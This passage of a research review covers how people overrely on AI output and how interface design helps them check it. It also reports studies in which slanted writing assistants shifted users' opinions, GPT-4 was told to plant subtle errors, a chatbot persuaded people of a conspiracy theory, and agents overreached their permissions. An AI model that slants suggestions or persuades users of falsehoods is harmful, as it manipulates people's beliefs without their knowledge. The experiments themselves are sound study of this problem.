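Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, *L* is the loss from accepting the error, and *c* is the effort of the check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. An AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was normally wrong 20% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could follow the line to see whether it crossed one instead of solving the maze themselves.

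People accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on small ones when no route was drawn, as the account predicts. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), drawing the route reduced overreliance. It made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. So the account predicts the direction of the effect better than it predicts how much effort a design has to save to reduce overreliance.

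Other experiments in the series varied how hard the explanation was to check. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes more work to check than a drawn line, because people have to trace it through the maze themselves. People overrelied on the AI less when the explanation was easier to check. They also overrelied less when the researchers paid more for correct answers, which suggests that people don't accept AI advice purely by reflex.

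These explanations were unusual because anyone can check a route through a maze, just as anyone can check the multiplication that shows 391 is not prime. Many other explanations make people trust the AI more whether it is right or wrong. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in the route, but a language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible mistake.

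### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

By the same reasoning, a better model can make checking not worth the time, even though it still makes errors. Suppose an error in an AI-written email takes an hour to fix, and a three-minute check finds 80% of errors. If 10% of the emails contain an error, each check saves an average of 4.8 minutes (0.10 × 0.8 × 60), so it is worth doing. If a newer model makes an error in only 3% of emails, each check saves an average of about 1.4 minutes but still takes three minutes, so a sensible user would stop checking.

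| Per 100 emails | Older model, user checks | Newer model, user doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the model | 10 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 0 |
| Errors sent | 2 | 3 |
| Time spent checking | 300 min | 0 min |
| Time spent putting sent errors right | 120 min | 180 min |
| Total time | 420 min | 180 min |

The newer model makes fewer errors, but three now reach the recipients instead of two. The user still saves four hours, which is worthwhile if the user has to correct those errors, but not if the recipients do. Similarly, a judge who skims an AI-written case summary saves the court time, but a mistake the judge misses may harm the defendant.

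Checking can also feel pointless when errors are rare, even if it is well worth doing. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous drug dose, the harm is as bad as losing 1,000 hours of work, and a three-minute check catches the error 80% of the time. Each check then saves the equivalent of 48 minutes on average (0.001 × 0.8 × 60,000), which is 16 times as long as it takes. But someone who checks 100 answers has about a 92% chance of finding no errors (0.9992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92), so most people will conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time.

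The maze experiments didn't test this, because the AI's accuracy normally stayed at 80%. Kelley and colleagues' survey offers some support, since a few respondents said they rarely checked because the AI was usually accurate. They also note that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler, but don't say whether it would increase or decrease.

People may also get worse at the checks they do carry out. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Checking a text differs because the reader has to compare meanings instead of spotting a shape. But if the same effect occurs there, *d* would fall along with *p*, and checking would become even less worthwhile.

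Designers can respond by making checks quicker. With the newer model in the email example, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 1.4 minutes. A link that opens the right passage might make checking that quick, but a citation to a sixty-page report would not.

### Making people think before they accept

Making checks easier won't help people who never consider checking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspect that people seldom think hard about each suggestion and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. They therefore tried cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think as they decide. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative.

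An interface can do this in several ways:

- It can ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's.
- It can delay the AI's answer.
- It can show the answer only when the user requests it.
- It can make the user look at the source or evidence first.
- It can ask the user to write a reason for accepting or rejecting the answer.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer carbohydrates. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by estimating how many carbohydrates it would cut and how similar it would taste.

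In one forcing design, people chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. A final group had no AI.

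The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better with no AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues, discussing this experiment, add that forcing made people less willing to accept correct suggestions. So part of the benefit probably came from people being more suspicious of suggestions in general, which makes them miss some right answers.

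People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how motivated someone is to think hard. The designs helped people with a high need for cognition more on average, so forcing people to think may do the least for those who are least inclined to check.

Each design that forces people to stop and think has weaknesses. Asking users to answer first suits a short question, but few people will write their own summary of a sixty-page report before reading the AI's. People who answer first may also give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's, as some did in the art experiment that Liu reanalysed. A delay requires little effort from users, who can spend it looking at their phones. If users must press a button to reveal the answer, they can easily press it every time without thinking.

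Asking people to read the evidence first seems well suited to AI summaries, but it has had little testing with them. VArify, the tool for food scientists, works this way, but only six food scientists tried it, too few to show whether reading the evidence first reduces overreliance.

### Asking students for a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a better test of forcing with a language model. Students in a university data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were meant to be sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws: one offered an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit the assignment.

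One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Both groups saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
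| Median decision time, leaving out students who accepted all eight | 2 min | 5 min |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and at least as many sound ones. This is better than the general suspicion that warnings and some forcing designs produce. The difference in how many students accepted every suggestion was less certain (p = .068).

Extra clicks alone made little difference to how many students accepted every suggestion. A third group could accept all eight at once, and 32% did so, compared with the 31% who accepted all eight one by one. This fits the cost-benefit account, because clicking "accept" eight times is still much less work than judging eight suggestions.

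Many of the written reasons had little substance. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote comments such as "it's reasonable" or repeated the benefits stated in GPT-4.1's output. Others gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion.

The students who rejected the false theory didn't always realize that it was false. In 24 cases they objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, and in 18 of those they gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was accurate. A student who rejects a false theory because it contradicts her hypothesis might well accept one that supports it.

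It also isn't clear why asking for reasons worked. Putting a judgment into words may have helped students think, but they also spent longer on each decision, and the request may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues argue that a hint alone would have made students reject more sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. That makes it less likely that a hint alone explains the result, but the benefit could still have come from the writing or from the extra time.

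### When friction is worth imposing

Forcing deliberately adds friction, and one objection is that people dislike it. The ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggest that they dislike the most effective versions most. A company that makes its customers stop and think may lose them to a competitor that doesn't.

People can also turn a forcing step into a routine, as they have with accepting terms and conditions. Some students in Tao and colleagues' study repeated the same stock reason within a set of only eight decisions. Someone who had to justify every suggestion for a year might rely even more on stock reasons such as "it's reasonable".

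None of these forcing experiments lasted long enough to show whether the benefit fades. Tao and colleagues' students made their decisions in a single class, and Buçinca and colleagues also tested people over a short period. Tao and colleagues hope that repeated practice will turn careful evaluation into a habit, but people might instead evaluate less carefully over time. Finding out would require an experiment that follows the same people for weeks or months.

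Friction may also widen the gap between more and less knowledgeable users. Tao and colleagues suspect that it mostly helps students who already know enough to recognize a bad suggestion. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured what each student knew beforehand.

A common reply to these objections is that designs should add friction only where the stakes are high or the output is doubtful. Tao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of why. Judging by the median times in the table, writing a reason took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion and prevented 24 bad acceptances for every 100 flawed suggestions. When half the suggestions are flawed, as in the experiment, that is about three minutes of extra work for each bad acceptance prevented. If one suggestion in ten were flawed and students caught the same share, it would be about 15 minutes, which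 is well worth spending to prevent a wrong drug dose but far too long for a misplaced comma.

High stakes seem to be a more dependable trigger for added friction than model uncertainty. Software that adds friction only when a model's confidence is low will miss the errors a model makes with high confidence. But software can detect that a sentence contains a dose, or that someone is about to send a document to a client, without determining whether the text is correct. It will sometimes be wrong about what matters to a particular person, so users should be able to ask for a check themselves.

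An interface could also add friction when people seem careless. Liu and colleagues suggest highlighting names and numbers when someone keeps pasting text, or asking people to confirm the goal of a task if they start prompting before they have read the task. They haven't tested these ideas. Some people paste quickly because they have already read the text, so the interface would sometimes interrupt people who were being careful.

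TraceMind could make such prompts more precise. It uses mouse movements, scrolling and edits to predict which facts in a draft the writer has failed to take in. Given one fact that a person recognized and one they missed, it could tell which was which about 81% of the time. Its published scores imply that it would flag roughly nine in ten of the missed facts and three in ten of the recognized ones. In a draft with 19 tested facts, about the average in the experiment, it would raise around nine flags, and about half would be unnecessary. The software would also have to record everything the writer does with the mouse and keyboard, which many people would find intrusive.

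Just before sending is a promising time to prompt people to check the text. Of the facts that people looked at again, they recognized more of those they had revisited near the end of the task. This may only be because those facts were fresh in their minds when the test began. Even so, a prompt just before sending would interrupt people once instead of at every suggestion, while they could still correct the text.

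## Correcting an error once it has been noticed

A prompt just before sending helps only if the writer can then correct the error. She may need to correct her own belief as well as the draft, which gives the wrong check-in time. Even after deleting the sentence, she may still assume that check-in is at 7:30. Most correction tools deal only with the draft.

### Repairing the text

Dismissing an output takes one click but throws away whatever was good in it. Editing in place keeps the good parts, though the writer has to know what should replace the bad ones. Undo restores an earlier version, but most programs undo changes in reverse order, so undoing an edit from ten minutes ago also removes everything written since.

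Chatbots make errors harder to correct because they usually return a complete new draft, which the writer has to compare with her own. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 American office workers. Most said they copied the changes they wanted by hand, but 17% said they copied the whole new version.

Laban and colleagues built a text editor called InkSync that shows AI suggestions as tracked changes instead:

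1. GPT-4 returns each edit as a pair, consisting of some exact text from the draft and its replacement. If the draft doesn't contain that text, the software discards the edit.
2. The editor underlines the passage and marks the deleted and inserted words in different colours.
3. The writer accepts or dismisses the edit. If she dismisses it, her original words stay as they were.

The prompt instructs GPT-4 to make several small edits instead of one large rewrite, so that a writer can reject one change without losing the others. But the chat panel also has a button that accepts all of GPT-4's edits at once, and using it is little safer than pasting in a new draft.

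In their first experiment, Laban and colleagues had 52 people customize emails from a fictional travel agency, each using three of six interfaces. People edited most slowly with a chatbot that gave suggestions only in the chat window. They were faster with no AI, and faster still when the AI's suggestions appeared as tracked changes, but tracked changes didn't make the emails significantly better than those written with the chatbot. Tracked changes make an error easy to remove but don't help people find it. The researchers checked 200 emails and found a major factual error in 12% of them, though they think they missed some errors.

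### Warn, verify and audit

InkSync has three further stages for catching factual errors. In the first, GPT-4 labels whether each edit adds information that wasn't in the draft. If it does, a warning that the information is unverified appears beside the accept and dismiss buttons. Laban and colleagues reason that a model may detect that a claim is new even when it can't detect that the claim is false. They labelled 200 edits by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them.

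In the second stage, the writer can click a "verify" button to get suggested web searches. She can run any of them and mark the edit as verified, incorrect or uncertain.

The third stage is an audit. Once the writer accepts an edit, its colours disappear and it looks like the rest of her text. The audit view highlights all the remaining AI text in the finished document, in yellow if it added information and in grey if it didn't, so that the writer or a colleague can check each passage.

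Laban and colleagues tested these stages by having 35 people write travel emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to put subtle errors into about half of its suggestions. Each person edited one email without the warnings and searches and one with them, then audited an email from an earlier task, with about five minutes for each task.

| | No warnings or searches | Warnings and searches |
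|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested per email | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted per email | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

When an audit was added, people kept out or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. This implies that the audit found roughly half of those the writer had accepted ((73 − 43.5) ÷ 56.5 ≈ 0.52), so a second look seems about as useful as the warnings and searches. Laban and colleagues claim in their summary that their verification procedure cut the number of inaccurate edits accepted by 44%, but that number fell by about a quarter. The 44% is the share of inaccurate edits that people kept out.

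Even with warnings, more than half of the inaccurate edits ended up in the email. Lack of time is a likely reason. A check took 44 seconds on average, and GPT-4 suggested about six edits per email, so checking them all would have taken nearly the whole session. People checked about two. The reported results don't include how many accurate edits people dismissed, so some of the improvement may have come from rejecting more edits overall, whether or not they were accurate.

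InkSync's warnings and audit view also miss omissions. Suppose GPT-4 tidies the sentence about the blood pressure drug by deleting "under sixty". The edit adds no information, so it triggers no warning, and once the writer accepts it, the audit view has no AI text to highlight. Her best chance to catch the error is before she accepts the edit, when the deleted words appear crossed out.

InkSync highlights every passage, whereas more recent tools such as TraceMind are meant to identify those that need a second look. Neither has been tested for long in ordinary work. Kelley and colleagues (2026) list warn, verify and audit among several proposed interfaces and note that little research exists on how people check AI output in everyday use.

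### Repairing a belief

A false claim may still affect a writer's judgment after she rejects it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) had 365 Americans read 12 short news messages about a warehouse fire blamed on oil paint and gas cylinders. One group read no correction, and the other three learned later in the story that the materials had never been there. Everyone then typed answers to questions such as how the fire could have been avoided.

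People who read no correction blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as those who read one. Still, 27% of the people who read a plain correction blamed the paint and gas in at least one answer even though they remembered the correction. Telling people that the original claim was a lie or an honest mistake made no clear difference.

The size of the effect varies a lot. In a second experiment with 158 people, 65% of those who read a plain correction to the warehouse story still used the false cause while remembering the correction, compared with only 22% for a story about a van crash wrongly blamed on a drunk driver. Each group had only about 20 people, and the new version of the warehouse story listed flammable substances among the common causes of industrial fires, which may have prompted some of the answers. Neither experiment included people who had never seen the false cause,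 so a few participants may have guessed it.

People may build up an account of what happened as they read, then revise it only partly when they learn that some of it is false. Schaper and Bayen (2026) found support for this in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, where 435 people read that a company had poisoned a town's water and then read a retraction. Knowing whether a source was a journalist or a blogger affected people's judgments only if they knew it before reading the source's claims. If the same holds for AI output, a label below an answer may come too late to affect how people judge it.

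Hey and colleagues cite research in which corrections worked better when they replaced the false explanation with another one, though the false explanation often still influenced people. An interface that flags a wrong folate dose should therefore show the correct dose and who it applies to. A note that the model sometimes produces false information would probably help much less.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with AI-written text in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They had ChatGPT write misleading arguments for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some of the arguments cited invented experts and statistics. In the second of two experiments, with 620 people, a 77-word correction after the ChatGPT article modestly reduced its influence (d = 0.36), but readers still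 agreed with the theory more than people who hadn't seen the article. Only readers who got both the correction and an earlier warning about AI were statistically indistinguishable from people who hadn't seen the article. The article was about as persuasive under a human name as under ChatGPT's, so the problem doesn't seem specific to AI.

A more thorough correction can work better. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and made people believe it more. The researchers then told them that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted each false claim. People ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their correction may have had only a modest effect because it was short and didn't address every argument.

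The evidence is less consistent when the false claim is about a person. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed findings on whether retracted allegations still affect people's impressions of someone. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, telling viewers that a video accusation was fake only partly reduced its effect on how guilty they thought the accused was.

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with an AI that made systematic errors, and they made the same errors when they later worked without it. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people judged whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells, which they could do well by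 themselves. Warning them about AI errors reduced the problem, but those who had used the AI still made more errors than those who had worked alone. Switching off a faulty tool may therefore not be enough, and people may need to learn which kind of case it got wrong.

### When an agent has already acted

When an agent carries out a task such as booking a trip or reorganizing files, some of the steps are hard or impossible to reverse. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of her code, though finding the faulty change takes longer when AI writes most of the code. But she may not be able to recover data that the code deleted when it ran.

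*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the main ways to keep people in control. A plan preview shows the intended steps before the agent starts. Step confirmation asks for approval before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. A pause or takeover button lets the user step in while the agent is working. The paper also recommends deciding in advance how much oversight to require for payments, deletions, passwords, permissions and messages to other people.

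Being able to take control of an agent is of limited use to people who don't know when to check its work. In the interviews and trials behind *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they had this problem. One participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When something went wrong, participants typically read the agent's history from the beginning, found the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work that followed.

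Checking an agent's work more often reduces how much it has to redo after a mistake. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and it has to redo the first wrong step and everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the agent will have completed about 12 good steps before its first mistake, on average, and will have to redo the other eight. If she checks every five steps, it will have to redo about three in total, ignoring new mistakes in the repeated work. The three extra checks save about five steps, which may or may not be worth the effort. But if step seven sends an email to a client, she needs to check before that step, because the email can't be taken back.

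Relying on users to correct errors assumes that they spot every mistake, and the evidence is discouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of a computer-use agent. People given a long record of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. With a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The final test used question-answering tasks, where users can still discard a wrong answer. The same rise in confidence would be more dangerous if they were approving a payment.

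The content of a confirmation screen may matter more than its presence. *SEAM* (2026) tested this on agents instead of people, pausing an agent on the last page of a booking and asking it whether to submit or stop. When the page itself showed the fact that made the booking harmful, the question cut harmful bookings by 17 to 27 percentage points. When the agent had read that fact several steps earlier, in an email, the question had almost no effect. People might do better, but someone who sees only "Confirm booking?" also has to remember what the email said. Showing the relevant line of the email on the confirmation page would remove that need.

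A list of completed actions works like InkSync's audit view. In the experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people reviewed every action the agent had carried out and marked each one as fine, unwanted or uncertain. Such a list can reveal a bad action that nobody noticed at the time, but marking an action as unwanted doesn't undo it if, for example, the agent has already sent an email.

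### The cost of putting things right

Recovering from an AI choice takes more work if it changed a text's wording than if it changed only how the text is displayed, and more still if it affected the outside world.

| | What the person has to do | What may be left over |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading grey phrase in GP-TSM | Read the grey words | A first impression from the black words |
| Bad tracked change | Click once, after a check if the error isn't obvious | A memory of the false claim |
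| Bad action by an agent | Find the step, correct it and have later steps redone | Anything irreversible, such as an email someone has read |

Glassman and colleagues call recovery nearly effortless with GP-TSM. The reader may also find the missing qualifier before she has relied much on her mistaken reading, but nobody has tested whether this stops the mistake from influencing her after she has corrected it.

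When errors are easy to reverse, it is also reasonable to check less beforehand, because a missed error does less damage. Designers can often make an agent's actions easier to reverse. An agent can save an email as a draft, move files to a recycle bin or change a copy of the code, and leave the final step to the user. The user then has only a few irreversible decisions to make and can focus on those.

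## How presentation sways people when no error is involved

Source links, flags and correction tools help people deal with wrong outputs. But an output in which every word is true can also change people's minds, or lead them to write something they wouldn't otherwise have written. Presentation bias is a shift in what someone concludes, writes or prefers that comes from how or when the output appeared rather than from reasons they would endorse.

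Presentation bias can occur when a model's output is correct, whereas overreliance requires a wrong output. Presentation bias also differs from legitimate persuasion, which works through reasons. A summary persuades a patient legitimately if it tells her about a side effect she hadn't heard of and she decides against the drug because of it. It biases her if she decides against the drug only because the side effects were listed before the benefits.

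### Two tests of the definition

Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit, and an AI summarizes the evidence in four true sentences. Two cover the benefits (fewer injuries and less noise), and two cover the drawbacks (slower buses and the cost of enforcement). One group of residents reads the benefits first, and another reads the drawbacks first. If the first group is more supportive, the order caused the difference, because both groups read the same facts. Checking the sentences against their sources would not reveal this effect.

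However, the order of points in a summary can carry information. Writers often put the most important point first, so a reader who gives it extra weight may be reasoning sensibly. If the software ranked the points by importance, and the reader would accept its ranking, the shift in her judgment isn't presentation bias. If the order was arbitrary, it misled her. Deciding whether a shift counts as presentation bias therefore requires knowing why the points appear in that order, and summaries seldom explain this.

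It is harder to tell whether a single default draft biases people. The student's AI-written email to her professor, for example, opens with an apology. If she reads it and decides that she does owe him one, the draft has given her a reason to keep it. If she keeps it only because it was there, that is presentation bias. But she might say that she kept it to save time and would gladly do so again. She endorses that reason, so it isn't bias under the definition, even if she would have sent a direct request had the draft opened with one.

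That seems right for a routine email, where she may not care how it opens. It is less convincing for a letter about the death penalty to a newspaper, because she presumably wants it to express her own view. For the letter, she would have to endorse the reasons for the opinion as well as the time she saved.

Asking people what influenced them can't conclusively show whether the presentation swayed them, because someone whose opinion has shifted may sincerely endorse the new one. Researchers instead compare groups that saw different presentations. This can show that a shift happened, but not which people would have thought differently had they seen another presentation.

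### An AI summary at the top of the page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran an experiment similar to the speed limit test. They showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the results. The others had no summary.

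The summaries moved people's attitudes towards the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). This could be legitimate persuasion, because the summaries contained information that the other pages may have lacked. Comparing the top and middle positions is a clearer test of presentation, because only the position changed. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes slightly more (p = .021), but position made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. When Xu and colleagues analysed the two kinds of summary separately, position had a significant effect only for summaries that stressed harms (d = 0.17).

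They interpret the result as anchoring on the first thing people see. A simpler explanation is that more people read a summary when it is at the top. In that case, the arguments persuaded people, and the layout determined how many read them before making up their minds.

Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the issue and people who trusted AI more. People new to a subject have the most to gain from a summary, but they also have fewer opinions of their own to compare it with.

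### Predictive text makes writing more predictable

Even suggestions with no political slant can change what people write. In *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked people to write image captions with different kinds of predictive text, the feature that offers likely next words on a phone keyboard. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the system had not predicted. Harvard SEAS's account of the research, *Predictive text systems change what we write*, adds that these captions referred to colour less.

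This happens because predictive text offers words that are likely in general, while the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another is often unlikely. A writer who wants to mention that detail has to ignore the suggestions and type it herself.

In his doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that suggesting whole phrases made people's writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did. When he gave the phrases a positive slant, people also wrote more positive things.

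Even when neither contains a mistake, a shorter caption may be worse than a longer one, depending on its purpose. Someone labelling holiday photographs may be glad to finish sooner, but a blind reader may need the missing detail.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggestions could also change opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It had hidden instructions to argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad. People could accept a suggestion one word at a time, ask for a new one or keep typing.

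People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. These shifts are small by the usual standards (d of about 0.2), but they followed a writing task of only a few minutes.

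Laziness explains part of the change in the writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds shifted towards the assistant's view by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers still shifted, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Of those it agreed with, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. People are therefore less likely to notice a slant that matches their own, and such a slant may strengthen an opinion they already hold.

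The shift in this experiment may not have been presentation bias, since the assistant may have supplied good arguments that people hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, partly because the writing already differed in the first sentence instead of drifting gradually. That is weak evidence, since a writer can accept suggestions in her first sentence before she has changed her mind. They also propose that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written a defence of social media may conclude that she approves of it.

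*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, is a larger study that separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of how people encountered them. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence.

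The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text. If the arguments alone had caused the shift, reading them should have changed opinions about as much. This is the clearest evidence of presentation bias in writing, although it doesn't establish the cause. People may have adopted opinions by writing them down, or paid more attention to words that appeared in the middle of their own sentences. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. If so, adopting the assistant's words can't be the whole explanation.

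Both studies used deliberately slanted assistants. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Ordinary assistants are probably more balanced on most topics, so they should shift opinions less. But a weak slant in a popular assistant could shift millions of people's opinions in the same direction, whereas the biases of millions of separate writers would partly cancel out.

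### Why warnings didn't help

In the 2026 study, the researchers also warned people that the assistant might be biased, some before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift.

A warning that an assistant is slanted doesn't identify a specific claim to reject, as a warning about a wrong drug dose does, because each suggestion may be true or at least reasonable. To correct for the slant, people would have to know what they would have thought without it. People warned in advance can refuse every suggestion, but then the assistant is useless to them, and those warned afterwards have already written the post.

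### Measuring how far AI shapes a text

A more specific warning would show writers how much of the AI's text has ended up in their own. Welzel and Vincent tried to measure this in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). They asked 47 people to read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", analyse a character's decision, and rewrite the ending from a policeman's point of view. Each person had an AI suggestion for only one of the two writing tasks. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so any influence came from text without known errors.

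They scored each answer for its similarity to the AI suggestion, even when the writer hadn't seen that suggestion. This matters because two people writing about the same story will share many words anyway. One of the four scores was the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either:

word overlap = words in both ÷ words in either

The average word overlap between texts rose from 0.093 without the suggestion to 0.108 with it. If each text contained 100 different words, two texts would share about 17 words without the suggestion and 19 or 20 with it. Similarity in sentence structure and in positive or negative tone also rose, with the clearest change in tone (p = .004). Similarity in overall meaning did not rise significantly.

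These differences are small, and Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory. They ran several related tests, and the word-overlap result was only just significant (p = .050), so it could easily be due to chance.

The suggestion had more effect on the analysis than on the rewritten ending. The AI had supplied a complete answer for the analysis but only an outline for the ending, and Welzel and Vincent suggest that outlines may leave writers more freedom. However, the tasks also differed, and a story can follow a five-point outline closely while sharing few of its words. More people said they used the outline (22) than the complete answer (15). An outline may influence the plot in a way that these scores largely don't measure.

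Welzel and Vincent distinguish such adoption from overreliance. A writer who borrows a clear sentence on purpose may have improved her text. They think adoption becomes a concern when the writer doesn't know how much she has borrowed, when the task was meant to show her own reasoning, or when the text misrepresents her views.

They then built an editor that shows the similarity scores while people write. The writer pastes in any AI text she has consulted, and bars beside her draft rise or fall as it becomes more or less like that text. Four students tried it. One noticed a bar jump after pasting a passage, and another kept trying to make the bars go "lower, like down, down". A third student, after seeing the bars, concluded they could rely on the AI more.

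The four students noticed the bars, but a sample that small can't show that the editor improves anyone's judgment. The bars make borrowed text easier to see, which is useful in a classroom, but they don't measure whether the writer has also adopted the AI's opinion. A writer can lower a word-overlap score by replacing words with synonyms while keeping the AI's argument. Someone whose view of the death penalty shifted, and who then expressed it in her own words, might see a low score and feel reassured.

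### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

In court, the stakes are higher and often nobody can say which answer is correct. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. After thinking about it for hours and finding the dictionaries unhelpful, he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. He agreed with the court's result but wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, suggesting that judges consider whether language models can help establish the ordinary meaning of words.

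Later that year, in *U.S. v. Deleon*, Newsom asked what it means for a robber to have "physically restrained" someone. The defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier while demanding money. This time Newsom put the question to three models ten times each. He found that the answers shared a "common core" in which physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device.

Nielsen and colleagues argue that the chat window made it harder for one judge to see how fragile a model's answers can be. It shows one answer from one model and offers no easy way to repeat a question many times, vary its wording or save the results. A single answer, even a bad one, can also anchor a judge's thinking. They cite a laboratory experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which an arbitrary number influenced sentencing at least as much as precedent did.

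To show what Newsom might have missed, they used ChainForge, a free tool that sends prompts to several models and displays the answers together. In March 2025, they asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the trampoline question ten times each.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is landscaping | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning towards yes | 2 | 0 |
| Leaning towards no | 0 | 10 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

Newsom reported that Bard's output was more equivocal than ChatGPT's but that both indicated the work might be landscaping. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court issued its decision. Newsom mentioned the replacement but did not include an answer from Gemini. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that repeating the exercise by hand and updating his appendix may have been too laborious.

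They also worry that judges will turn to AI mainly in close cases, when dictionaries and precedent have failed and judges have little left to check an answer against. In other research they cite, child protection workers relied more on an algorithm when they were less certain. Nobody has tested whether judges do the same.

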